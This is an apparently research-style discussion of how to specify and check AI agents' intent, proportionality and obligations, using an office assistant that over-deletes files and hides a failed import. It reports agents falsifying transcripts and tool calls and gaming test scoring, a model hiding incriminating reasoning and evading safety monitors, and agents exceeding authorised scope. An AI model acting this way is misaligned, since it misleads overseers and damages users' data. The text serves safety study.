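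At least 20% of the agents in the dataset clearly considered tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, all small in scale as far as METR could tell. But the agents showed little interest in manipulating their chains of thought, and one wondered whether anybody logged its thoughts. The reasoning in this incident may therefore have been more trustworthy than the record of actions, the reverse of what one would expect with people. That may change once models expect someone to read their reasoning.

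According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, the new model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to escape detection, and the company found no evidence of reasoning hidden in seemingly unrelated text. OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper the year before that called monitoring chains of thought valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

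A model's reasoning may be less incriminating because the model has fewer bad aims or because it does not reveal them. OpenAI has some evidence for the first explanation, because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But auditors cannot tell from the reasoning alone which explanation is correct, and OpenAI concludes that they need methods beyond reading it.

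#### Changed circumstances

An alternative is to rerun the agent with one thing changed. *Why Did My Model Do That?* applies this to a model that reports wrongdoing at a company. With the content held constant, the model disclosed the wrongdoing in 88% of runs when the recipient was the board, 29% when it was a reporter, 23% when it was a regulator, and 11% when it was the company's landlords. A model acting purely on principle should have disclosed more evenly, and one that wanted public accountability should have favoured the reporter and the regulator. The post concludes that the recipient's financial stake in the company matters. Asking the model about its motives did not help much, because it endorsed many of them.

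The rates are solid evidence against those two explanations but weaker evidence for the financial one. A board and a landlord differ in their exposure to losses, but an employee would also normally report to a board.

Ward and colleagues ran into this difficulty with GPT-4. Some of their tests went as expected. When told to make a user say "banana", the model kept steering the conversation towards the word, stopped when the user said it unprompted, and carried on when the user said "apple" instead. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. More likely, the extra sentence alerted the model to what the text was about, or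 made it weigh harmlessness more heavily.

The same could happen in the office, because telling the assistant that the manager already knows about the import removes the reason to hide it but also suggests that the manager is paying attention. An assistant that becomes more careful about all deletions when it thinks it is being watched would look like one that had been hiding something. A tester can reduce this risk by removing the reason to hide the import in several ways, such as deleting the record beforehand without mentioning it in the prompt, and checking whether the assistant reacts the same way each time.

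METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gave little weight to synthetic demonstrations and benchmarks of models' propensities. It relied more on real incidents, the incentives that training had created, and companies' own attempts to provoke misbehaviour.

#### Internal representations

Interpretability researchers look for patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts. Suppose one pattern is active whenever a model hides an error, and it is active at step 6. This is some evidence of concealment, but the pattern may also appear when the model reads about concealment, or considers it and decides against it. To show that the concept was a reason for the deletion, the researchers would have to suppress the pattern and see whether the assistant clears the cache instead. This is again a counterfactual test, but the change is made inside the model, so the model isn't given a suspicious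 new sentence to read. However, suppressing one pattern can disturb others.

### Forbidding the act instead

A developer might prefer to leave intent out of the rules because it is so hard to establish. Some researchers already avoid the concept. Ward and colleagues cite a study of manipulation that describes a system only as acting "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, and a study of lying that omits the intention to deceive because nobody has clearly defined intention for language models.

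The case for this approach is very strong for a program that has to approve or block the call at step 6. The program receives the same call in both runs, and in both the manager loses the only record of the import. If *only_record* means that the folder about to be deleted holds the only record of a failed import, the rule G(delete → ¬only_record) prevents the loss whatever the assistant's aim. It also covers honest mistakes, which a rule about aims does not.

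An agent that is forbidden one action can look for another way to achieve its aim. An assistant forbidden to delete the logs could overwrite them, edit the relevant lines or move the folder somewhere nobody looks. The agents in METR's investigation pursued several methods in parallel to make their results look legitimate, including altering the test targets, the logs and the scoring process. A list of forbidden actions long enough to stop such an agent would also block much routine work.

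It is often better to protect the thing that the forbidden aim threatens. The rule

G(import_failed → G record)

requires that once an import has failed, a record of it exists at every later step. It applies to every method of destroying the record, including those that nobody has thought of, and storage that only allows additions can enforce it. Like a list of acts, it is an ordinary trace property. Its weakness is that someone must have foreseen that an agent might want to hide a failed import, whereas "do not hide your mistakes" also covers the mistakes that nobody foresaw.

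Intent also affects how the manager should respond after the damage is done. If the assistant thought the folder was a duplicate, the manager can give the folders clearer names. If it was hiding its mistake, clearer names would only help it find the next record, so the manager should take away its access to the drive.

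## Proportionality of actions to the request

The manager's fourth complaint was that the assistant removed 200 GB when asked for 10. The manager had asked for space and agreed to let the assistant delete old files, so the assistant could claim permission for everything it did. To support the complaint, we need a standard for how far an agent may go when doing something it is allowed to do. Courts in Canada, Britain and the European Union now apply versions of such a standard to governments. It grew out of German administrative law.

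### Four steps from public law

An action is *proportionate* if it passes four steps:

1. *Legitimate aim*: it serves an aim that the agent may pursue.
2. *Suitability*: it helps to achieve that aim.
3. *Necessity*: no less harmful means would achieve the aim.
4. *Balance*: what it gains is worth the harm it does.

The steps need increasingly demanding information.

| Step | Question about the deletion | What a checker has to know |
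|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Was the deletion meant to free space for the manager? | The request and the assistant's own aim |
| Suitability | Does the deletion free space? | The sizes of the folders |
| Necessity | Could the assistant have freed 10 GB with less harm? | The other means available, whether each would have worked, and the harm each would have done |
| Balance | Is 10 GB of space worth what the team lost? | A way to weigh space against lost files |

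Courts differ on how effective an alternative must be. German courts consider a milder measure only if it is equally effective, while British courts ask whether it would have compromised the objective unacceptably. If emptying a folder of temporary files would free 9.5 GB, the German test would not count it as an alternative to a deletion that frees 10 GB. The British test might, depending on whether the manager needs the other half gigabyte. A developer who writes "at least 10 GB" into a rule has chosen the stricter German test.

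### Three ways to free 10 GB

Suppose a different drive gives the assistant three options, and the manager has scored the harm of each.

| Action | Space freed | What happens to the data | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty a cache | 12 GB | Software rebuilds it when needed | 1 |
| Remove old exports | 15 GB | Anyone can restore them for 30 days | 3 |
| Erase a project archive | 400 GB | It is gone for good | 40 |

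All three actions serve the manager's aim and free enough space, so they pass the first two steps. Only emptying the cache passes the third. If the drive had no cache, removing the exports would pass that step. If the drive held only the archive, even erasing the archive would pass, because the only less harmful option, doing nothing, would free no space. Only the last step could then rule out erasing it. If 10 GB of space is worth 5 to the manager on the same scale, the assistant should leave the archive alone and report that it found no reasonable way to free the space.

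The manager's original complaint can be checked without harm scores. The assistant deleted three folders when one of them was enough, and deleting one folder cannot do more harm than deleting the same folder and two others. The sizes in the listing at step 4 therefore show that deleting the other two was unnecessary. Harm scores matter when the alternatives involve different files.

### A formula that the worst agent satisfies

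Necessity compares what the agent did with what it might have done, so HyperLTL, which compares runs, looks like the right logic. Let *freed* mean that the assistant has freed at least 10 GB, and let h_k mean that the total harm so far is at least k. HyperLTL contains no numbers, so "harm_π ≤ harm_π′" abbreviates forty conditions, one for each k from 1 to 40, stating that if h_k ever holds on π, it also holds at some point on π′. The requirement is then

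∀π ∀π′ [(start_π = start_π′ ∧ F freed_π′) → harm_π ≤ harm_π′].

Proportionality requires that, for any two runs that start from the same request and the same drive, the first does no more harm than the second if the second succeeds. The drive has to be the same because removing the exports is fine when there is no cache to remove instead.

This formula can allow a destructive agent and rule out a careful one. An agent that always erases the archive satisfies it, because every run does the same 40 units of harm. An agent that empties the cache in 99 sessions out of 100 and removes the exports in the other one violates it, because removing the exports does 3 units of harm and emptying the cache does 1.

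This happens because, in Clarkson and colleagues' semantics, the quantifiers range over a fixed set containing only the traces the system itself produces. If an agent never empties the cache, there is no better run to compare with. A developer could even make the second agent comply by removing the 99 good sessions from its behaviour. Replacing ∀π′ with ∃π′ would not help, since both quantifiers range over the same set.

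### What was available to the agent

The simplest repair is to evaluate the formula over a larger set, containing every run that any assistant could produce with these tools, with a proposition *own* marking the runs of the assistant under test. If the formula requires *own* of π but not of π′, the archive-erasing agent fails, because some other assistant could have emptied the cache. HyperCTL\*, which Clarkson and colleagues introduced alongside HyperLTL, allows quantifiers anywhere in a formula, so a formula can describe a run up to the deletion and then quantify over the other ways that run could have continued.

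However, some possible runs are beyond the agent's control. For example, Omar might delete 20 GB of old videos from the same drive this afternoon, which would free the space without any harm even if the assistant did nothing. Compared with that run, even emptying the cache is excessive, so the comparison should cover only results that the assistant could have brought about itself.

*Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in 1997, expresses this kind of ability. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ φ means that agent a has a strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. Define

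avail_k = ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ (¬h_k U (freed ∧ ¬h_k)),

which means that the assistant can free the space while keeping the total harm below k. Necessity then requires, for every k, that if avail_k holds at the start, h_k never becomes true during the run.

In the example, avail_2 holds because emptying the cache does only 1 unit of harm. The total harm must therefore stay below 2, which rules out removing the exports. If there were no cache, avail_4 would be the first of these propositions to hold, so the assistant could do up to 3 units of harm. Omar's videos no longer matter, because the assistant has no strategy that makes him delete them.

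The original ATL assumes that the agent can see everything. Suppose the drive has two folders that look like caches, but a colleague keeps unsaved drafts in one of them. A strategy that empties the right folder exists, so avail_2 holds even if the assistant cannot find out which folder that is. Like the knowledge operator K, later versions of the logic take into account which situations the agent cannot distinguish. They count only strategies that choose the same action in situations that look the same to the agent. If the assistant can open both folders, such a strategy would do that first. These versions are much harder to use. With complete information, checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula, but no algorithm works in every case for agents with partial information and unlimited memory.

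Necessity fails the system-dependence test. If the assistant removes the exports without checking whether the drive also has a cache, the run is the same either way, but the removal is necessary only if there is no cache. As with knowledge, working out each avail_k in advance would turn the rule into an ordinary LTLf formula, but that requires a complete model of the office.

An easier method is to compare the agent with a single *reference policy*, such as a program that always deletes the least harmful folder that is large enough. A tester can run both on copies of the drive and require the agent to do no more harm than the program. This gives the wrong result if the program leaves out a less harmful option. For example, if it doesn't include the cache among the folders it can delete, an agent that removes the exports will pass.

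### Necessity as a benchmark

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the modelling problem by fixing the set of alternatives. Each of the 544 scenarios in its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. For example, an agent that has to change an employee's line manager can use the personnel system, which validates and logs the change, or write directly to the database. A choice is *over-privileged* if a sufficient tool with lower privilege is still available and has not yet been ruled out. This test applies the necessity step to a tool's power instead of its harm. Because the benchmark guarantees that every tool is sufficient, a program can determine from the trace whether a choice was over-privileged.

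Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The small Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models made these choices more often after tool failures, even though the errors were temporary and unrelated to privilege. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 scenarios after trying two.

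The benchmark counts an ordinary tool as ruled out once the agent has tried it. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) point out that this is lenient, since every ordinary tool works on the second call. An agent that tries all three ordinary tools once and then writes to the database passes, even though retrying one would have been enough.

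They also tested whether agents choose powerful tools because they don't recognise them as powerful. They added a note to each tool's description giving its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10. This reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while notes about response times in the same format had no such effect. On most models, though, the agents mainly tried the ordinary tools first and then still switched to a powerful one. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the configuration that improved most, the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, which still left about half without a safe completion.

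### Counterfactual temporal logics

The complaint "it could have emptied the cache instead" is counterfactual, and computer scientists have developed temporal logics for counterfactual statements. *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) studies the causes of what a system does while it interacts with its environment. It treats causes and effects as trace properties, so a cause can be a pattern such as "the assistant deletes something after every request". Checking whether a property is a cause requires comparing traces, which makes it a hyperproperty problem. At first, a user had to propose a cause or have a program try candidates one by one. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that constructs causes directly.

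*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) adds the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual operators to temporal logic. The formula φ □→ ψ means "if φ had been true, ψ would have been true". Roughly, it holds on a trace if ψ is true on all the closest traces where φ is true. A "might" operator requires ψ to be true on at least one of them. One trace is closer than another if its differences from the original trace are a proper subset of the other's.

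Let *cache* mean that the assistant empties the cache and *erase* that it erases the archive. After an assistant has erased the archive, the manager's complaint becomes

(F cache ∧ G ¬erase) □→ (F freed ∧ G ¬h_2).

If the assistant had emptied the cache and left the archive alone, it would have freed the space with less than 2 units of harm. Without the condition G ¬erase, the closest alternative would be one in which the assistant empties the cache and also erases the archive, because that differs less from what it actually did.

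For proportionality, the main advantage of this logic is that the developer separately chooses the *universe* of traces from which the alternatives come. In Finkbeiner and Siber's elevator example, the universe contains every trace consistent with how the elevator moves between floors. For the assistant, it would contain every trace that the drive and the tools permit, including better options that the agent never takes. An algorithm can then decide whether a formula holds on a given trace.

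A "would" formula is true whenever nothing in the universe satisfies its "if" part, which can mislead a developer. On a drive without a cache, the formula above would be true, and a checker that relied on it would flag the assistant for ignoring a cache that did not exist. The "might" version is false in that case.

Whether an action was necessary depends on how it compares with the least harmful alternative that works, however different that is from what the agent did. The closest alternative can be the wrong comparison. When the assistant erases the archive to free space, the smallest change that preserves the archive is to skip the deletion and do nothing else. That would have freed no space, so erasing the archive was a cause of the free space. But it was not necessary in the legal sense, because the assistant could have emptied the cache instead.

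When traces are infinite, there may be no closest alternative. For example, if an agent never checks its backups, no trace in which it checks them infinitely often is the closest to the original, because removing one check gives a closer trace that still contains infinitely many. Finkbeiner and Siber handle such cases by asking whether ψ holds on all traces that satisfy φ and are close enough to the original. The problem does not arise for sessions with a fixed maximum length.

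### Impact measures and their baselines

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by maximising a numerical reward, tried to do without a list of alternatives. When an agent changed the world beyond its task, they subtracted a penalty from its reward. An *impact measure* calculates this penalty. It needs a *baseline*, the state of the world to compare with, and a way to measure how far the agent's actions have moved the world from that state.

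*Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for closing off options. Let R(s, x) express how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, from 0 for never to 1 for immediately. With b as the baseline and s as the current state, the penalty is the average over all states x of

max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x)).

A simplified version of the drive example has three situations: the cache is full, the exports are present, and the archive is present. If rebuilding the cache has a reachability of 0.9, restoring the exports has 0.8, and the archive cannot be restored, the penalty is 0.1/3 ≈ 0.03 for emptying the cache, 0.2/3 ≈ 0.07 for removing the exports, and 1/3 ≈ 0.33 for erasing the archive. This is the same order as the manager's scores. But permanently erasing a folder of old lunch menus would also get a penalty of 0.33, because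 the measure counts lost options regardless of whether anyone would miss them. The designer can give some states more weight, but then has to decide which ones matter more.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020, uses a set of additional goals. The penalty for an action a in state s is proportional to

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could expect to pursue goal i afterwards, and ∅ means doing nothing. Because of the absolute value, gains also count. An assistant that gives itself administrator rights over the drive becomes better at pursuing almost any goal, so it pays a penalty even though it has destroyed nothing. In small simulated worlds, the method worked even with randomly chosen goals.

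Each choice of baseline has a drawback. If the baseline is the state at the start of the session, the agent has a reason to undo other people's work. When Priya deletes a draft, the drive no longer matches its earlier state, and restoring the draft would reduce the penalty. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, the drive would have stayed full, so the agent could earn its reward for freeing 10 GB and then lower its penalty by filling the space with junk. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, as AUP does, removes both incentives, but it also removes the agent's reason to prevent delayed damage from its own earlier actions. If the assistant has started a job that will overwrite the archive tonight, doing nothing now lets the job run, so the agent incurs no penalty for failing to stop it.

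In 2020, Turner and colleagues applied AUP to SafeLife, a larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, where it reduced side effects. The same year, Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding agents for preserving their ability to carry out future tasks. Both methods are hard to apply to current office agents because they require either a model of which states are reachable or a learned value for each action, and nobody has these for a company's mailbox and shared drive.

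Work on language-model agents still uses reversibility, but usually as a label on a tool. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a guard that blocks calls whose actions are hard to reverse. According to the same paper, the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and tools, also lets a server mark a tool as "destructive" or "read-only", although agents may ignore these hints. A label is much easier to apply than an impact measure but much cruder, because `delete_files` gets the same label whether its argument is the cache or the archive.

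### Caps, allowlists and confirmations

Most developers use ordinary trace properties as rules. A monitor can check these from the trace, but each rule sometimes gives the wrong answer.

| Rule | An action it wrongly allows | An action it wrongly obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| At most five delete calls | One call that erases the archive | Removing six empty folders one by one |
| At most 20 GB deleted | Deleting `import_logs`, which is 3 GB and the only record of the failed import | Emptying a 50 GB cache after a request for 40 GB |
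| Delete only the cache and the exports | Removing the exports when emptying the cache would do | Erasing the archive when the manager has asked for exactly that |
| Ask before any deletion over 10 GB | Deleting 400 GB in pieces of 9 GB | Emptying the 12 GB cache |

A developer can fix individual cases. A counter for the total deleted stops the agent from splitting up a large deletion, and a cap of twice the requested amount scales with the request. But this cap still allows the agent to remove the exports instead of emptying the cache, since 15 GB is under the 20 GB limit. The rule doesn't compare the deletion with alternatives, so changing its numbers can't make it test whether the deletion was necessary.

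Caps work well against repeated actions, a common kind of excess. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites a 2026 finding that frontier agents repeated a write in 56% to 74% of episodes in which the outcome of the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. A limit of one refund per order would prevent an agent from paying the same refund twice.

Asking for confirmation helps only if the question gives the user the facts they need to decide. At step 5, the manager agreed to "Delete old files to free space on the shared drive?", which didn't mention the size of the folders or that deleting one of them would be enough. A better question would be "Emptying the cache would free 12 GB without permanently losing anything. Shall I do that?" To ask this, the assistant must first have found the best option.

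### Exceeding authority and overdoing the job

An agent can act within its authority and still do too much, or exceed its authority while doing very little harm. Suppose the manager has authorised the assistant to delete anything on the shared drive but nothing on employees' laptops:

| | Proportionate | Disproportionate |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | Emptying the shared cache | Erasing the shared archive when the cache would do |
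| **Unauthorised** | Emptying the cache on Omar's laptop when nothing else can free the space he needs | Erasing Omar's archive |

Authority is much easier to express as a trace property. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which introduces the office benchmark SABENCH, specifies a set of permitted changes for every task and calls any other change "collateral damage". The damage is W \ A, where W is the set of changes the agent made and A is the set it was allowed to make. A program can calculate this from the trace. The paper emphasises that this measures compliance with the authorisation, not the severity of the harm, so an unwanted comment on a support ticket counts as much as a cancelled series of meetings.

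Permission systems restrict an agent to its permitted tools but, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, do not make it choose the least powerful of them. In practice, the requirement to stay within what the user authorised overlaps with the requirement to act proportionately. Few users list what an assistant may do, and most would say that a request to "free some space" implies permission for whatever the job reasonably needs. An annotator deciding what such a request authorises is therefore also judging what is proportionate.

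### How often agents exceed a request

Agents exceed ordinary requests fairly often, even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Across 11 models and 201 tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The agent's authority was clear in most tasks, but some requests were ambiguous, and the safe response was to ask before changing anything. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" when there are two such emails. The agents made a change without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous cases. When the ambiguous tasks are excluded, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, so much of the problem comes from agents guessing what the user meant.

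Models that were about equally good at the tasks differed greatly in restraint. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. *ScopeBench* (2026) also found that capability and respect for stated limits are not closely related in security tasks. Checking only for tasks solved by a forbidden route would have missed 331 violations in runs where the agent submitted no answer.

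Coding agents can do more damage, because they usually have access to files and the command line. One task in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is to tidy a folder that contains two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old file with the only copy of a database password. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the password file. The full benchmark has 500 tasks, and the table shows the percentage of runs with at least one action outside the scope of the request.

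| Agent framework | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

OpenHands asks for confirmation before continuing, while the other three frameworks are more permissive. The same Claude model went out of scope in 27.7% of runs under one framework and 1.1% under another, and OpenHands completed at least as many tasks as the others. This is good evidence for confirmations, although its figures leave out runs that timed out.

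Qu and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the agent its limits. On 76 selected tasks, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not state what the user had consented to, and in none when it did. The effect was only 2.6 percentage points in the main benchmark, where other features of the tasks also varied, so stating the scope is worth doing but may not change much.

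*SNARE* (2026) reports a higher overall rate, with agents taking out-of-scope actions on 19.51% of 10,000 harmless coding requests. But its method steers each agent towards the scenarios that most often provoke such actions, so this figure is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use.

Developers' own tests show the problem too. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it told users about its work. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model would proceed without asking permission and sometimes use external tools and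 services even when that might be unsafe.

These findings concern authority more than proportionality. SABENCH, for example, would not count it as a failure if an agent erased the archive after the user had authorised it to delete anything on the drive. ToolPrivBench comes closer to measuring proportionality, but it compares the power of tools, and an agent can use a powerful tool to change a single record.

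Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". The same release was better at persisting with tasks but worse at respecting limits. The necessity step guards only against exceeding scope, since an agent that never frees any space does no harm and therefore passes.

### Why balance remains a value judgement

Even if the assistant has a perfect model of the drive and knows exactly what each option would do, it can't tell whether to erase the archive when that is the only way to free 10 GB. The answer depends on how much the space is worth to the manager, which nothing on the drive determines. If the space is worth 5, the archive is worth more. If the manager needs the space within the hour to submit a bid worth 50 on the same scale, the archive is worth less.

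The necessity step depends on values too, because it needs a ranking of harms. Emptying the cache might slow down twelve people for an hour, while removing the exports inconveniences only Omar. Whether twelve small annoyances are worse than one larger one is a moral question, and the scores of 1 and 3 in the example already depend on an answer to it.

People can agree on some of these rankings. Parkinson and colleagues had a language model score each tool using written criteria, such as how far its effects reach and whether it bypasses validation. For 88% of a sample of 150 tools, an independent rater's score was within two points of the model's. But agreement with one rater is limited evidence, and it is easier to agree that a tool is powerful than to agree on when using it is worthwhile.

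Gains and harms are harder to compare when they are of different kinds. The American judge Antonin Scalia complained in 1988 that weighing such interests was like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Courts balance them anyway, and give reasons that others can challenge. A developer can fix an exchange rate in advance, for example by allowing at most 1 unit of harm for every 2 GB requested. A request for 10 GB would then allow up to 5 units, so the assistant may remove the exports but not erase the archive. The rule is a trace property if the log includes the harm scores, but the choice of exchange rate is a matter of opinion about the value of space.

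When nobody has settled a decision in advance, the assistant can search for alternatives, discard those that are more harmful than they need to be, and present the least harmful one along with the harm it would do. The manager then only has to answer a question such as "The only way to free 10 GB is to erase the project archive permanently. Is it worth it?"

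## Obligations, violations and what follows from them

When the assistant told the team about Priya's chemotherapy, it violated the office's disclosure rule, and nothing it did afterwards could change that. But the manager would think better of an assistant that wrote to Priya at once to apologise than of one that went on to tidy the shared drive. The duty to apologise is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, one that arises because the agent has violated another obligation.

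A temporal formula describes what happens on every allowed trace, whereas an obligation describes what ought to happen and still applies on traces where the agent does something else. Philosophers and logicians have worked on this difference since the 1950s.

### Ideal worlds

*Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its best-known system, *standard deontic logic*, took shape after Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains the system's semantics using possible worlds. Some worlds are ideal relative to ours, meaning that nobody in them violates an obligation that holds here. O p, "it ought to be that p", is true when p holds in all the ideal worlds. P p, "p is permitted", is true when p holds in at least one of them, so it is equivalent to ¬O ¬p. O ¬p means that p is prohibited.

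Two principles of the system matter here:

- If O(p → q) and O p, then O q.
- If O p, then not O ¬p. This rules out conflicting obligations, and it holds because there is always at least one ideal world.

O p does not imply p, because our world need not be ideal. By contrast, p holds at every step of a trace that satisfies G p.

### Chisholm's paradox in the office

In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found four ordinary sentences that standard deontic logic could not represent. Here is a version for the assistant:

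1. It ought not to disclose Priya's illness.
2. If it does not disclose the illness, it ought not to send her an apology.
3. If it does disclose the illness, it ought to send her an apology.
4. It discloses the illness.

The sentences are consistent and none follows from the others, and a good formalisation should preserve both features. Let d mean that the assistant discloses the illness and a that it apologises. Sentence 1 is O ¬d and sentence 4 is d, but the two conditionals can be written in more than one way.

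| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬d → ¬a) | d → O a | The four sentences contradict one another |
| O(¬d → ¬a) | O(d → a) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| ¬d → O ¬a | d → O a | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |

In the first row, O ¬d and O(¬d → ¬a) imply O ¬a, but d and d → O a imply O a. The logic does not allow both O ¬a and O a.

The second row avoids the contradiction by moving O to the front of sentence 3. In every ideal world, the assistant keeps the illness private, so any statement that begins "if it discloses the illness" is true there, whatever follows. The logic therefore also implies O(d → e), where e means that the assistant forwards the diagnosis to every customer. The third row has the same fault in sentence 2. The assistant did disclose the illness, so the condition "if it does not disclose it" is false, which makes the whole sentence true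 whatever follows.

Giving up the principle against conflicting obligations does not help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that the first row would still imply both O a and O ¬a. Both can hold only if there are no ideal worlds, in which case everything is obligatory. The formulas also imply O(¬d ∧ a), so the assistant ought to keep the illness private and apologise for disclosing it.

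The contradiction comes from two kinds of inference that seem reasonable separately. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) distinguishes *factual detachment*, which derives an obligation from a fact, from *deontic detachment*, which derives one from another obligation. Factual detachment gives the assistant a duty to apologise because it disclosed the illness, while deontic detachment gives it a duty not to apologise because it has a duty not to disclose.

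### Later treatments of violated obligations

The most common repair is to make conditional obligation a basic notion. O(q | p) means that q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. Suppose the manager ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. No disclosure and no apology
2. No disclosure and a needless apology
3. Disclosure followed by an apology
4. Disclosure and no apology

The best outcome overall has no disclosure, the best one without a disclosure has no apology, and the best one with a disclosure has an apology. All three obligations therefore hold without contradiction. They are also independent, since swapping the ranks of the two outcomes with a disclosure would change only the duty to apologise.

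After step 3, the manager wants to conclude unconditionally that the assistant ought to apologise. This solution doesn't allow that conclusion, because the best outcome overall still contains no apology, which makes the unconditional O a false. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) identifies factual detachment as the weak point of logics that rank outcomes. It instead represents conditional norms explicitly, so that the duty follows once the condition is met. In that logic, norms can also depend on what an agent believes, such as "if you believe a message is confidential, do not forward it".

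Adding time is a natural solution for agents because they act in steps. Before step 3, the assistant ought not to disclose the illness. From step 3 on, the disclosure cannot be undone, and the assistant ought to apologise. The two duties hold at different times, so they cannot clash. Adding time does not help when both duties apply at the same moment. For example, the shared drive ought to hold no copy of Priya's message, but if it holds one, that copy ought to be encrypted.

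Carmo and Jones (2002) distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, the assistant keeps quiet about the illness and has nothing to apologise for, but once the disclosure is fixed, its actual obligation is to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that what counts as "fixed" here depends partly on what the agent has decided. An assistant that had decided to disclose the illness would already have an actual obligation to apologise, although it could still change its mind.

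Other logicians use *defeasible* rules, which hold unless a stronger rule or an exception applies. These rules handle exceptions well, but a defeated rule must not be confused with a violated one. If Priya agrees to the email, the prohibition no longer applies and nobody owes her anything. If the assistant sends the email without asking her, the prohibition still applies and the assistant has violated it. Treating the second case as an exception would remove the reason for the apology.

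### Governatori's case against temporal logic

All this work was done with special operators. Developers of agents mostly use temporal logic, and Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that it may be unsuitable for real norms. His example is an invented privacy act with three sections:

- Collecting personal information (A) is forbidden without a court order (C).
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before anyone accesses it (B) excuses the collection.
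- Collecting medical information (D) is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information at step 1, then destroys the personal information at step 2 without looking at it. The destruction excuses the offence of collecting personal information but does not make that collection *permitted*, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, and all agreed.

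He then translates the act into linear temporal logic. Since a prohibition must hold throughout, he writes it with G. In deontic logic, "permitted" means "not forbidden", and ¬G ¬A is the same as F A, so "A is permitted" becomes "A eventually happens". He also defines ¬A ⊗ B, which is true if A never happens, or if it happens and B happens then or later. The act becomes four formulas:

| Formula | Intended meaning | Why the company's run satisfies it |
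|---|---|---|
| ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without an order, A is forbidden, but B makes up for it | B follows A |
| C → F A | With an order, A is permitted | There is never an order |
| G ¬A → G ¬D | If A is forbidden, so is D | A happens, so the "if" part is false |
| F A → F D | If A is permitted, so is D | Both happen |

The run satisfies all four formulas, so a checker would pass it, even though the company broke the law.

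#### The reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, answer that the fault lies in the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will happen", and nobody has to translate it that way. They sort the possible runs into three classes using ordinary temporal formulas, given here in slightly simplified form:

| Class | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
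| Weakly compliant | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) |
| Violating | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))) |

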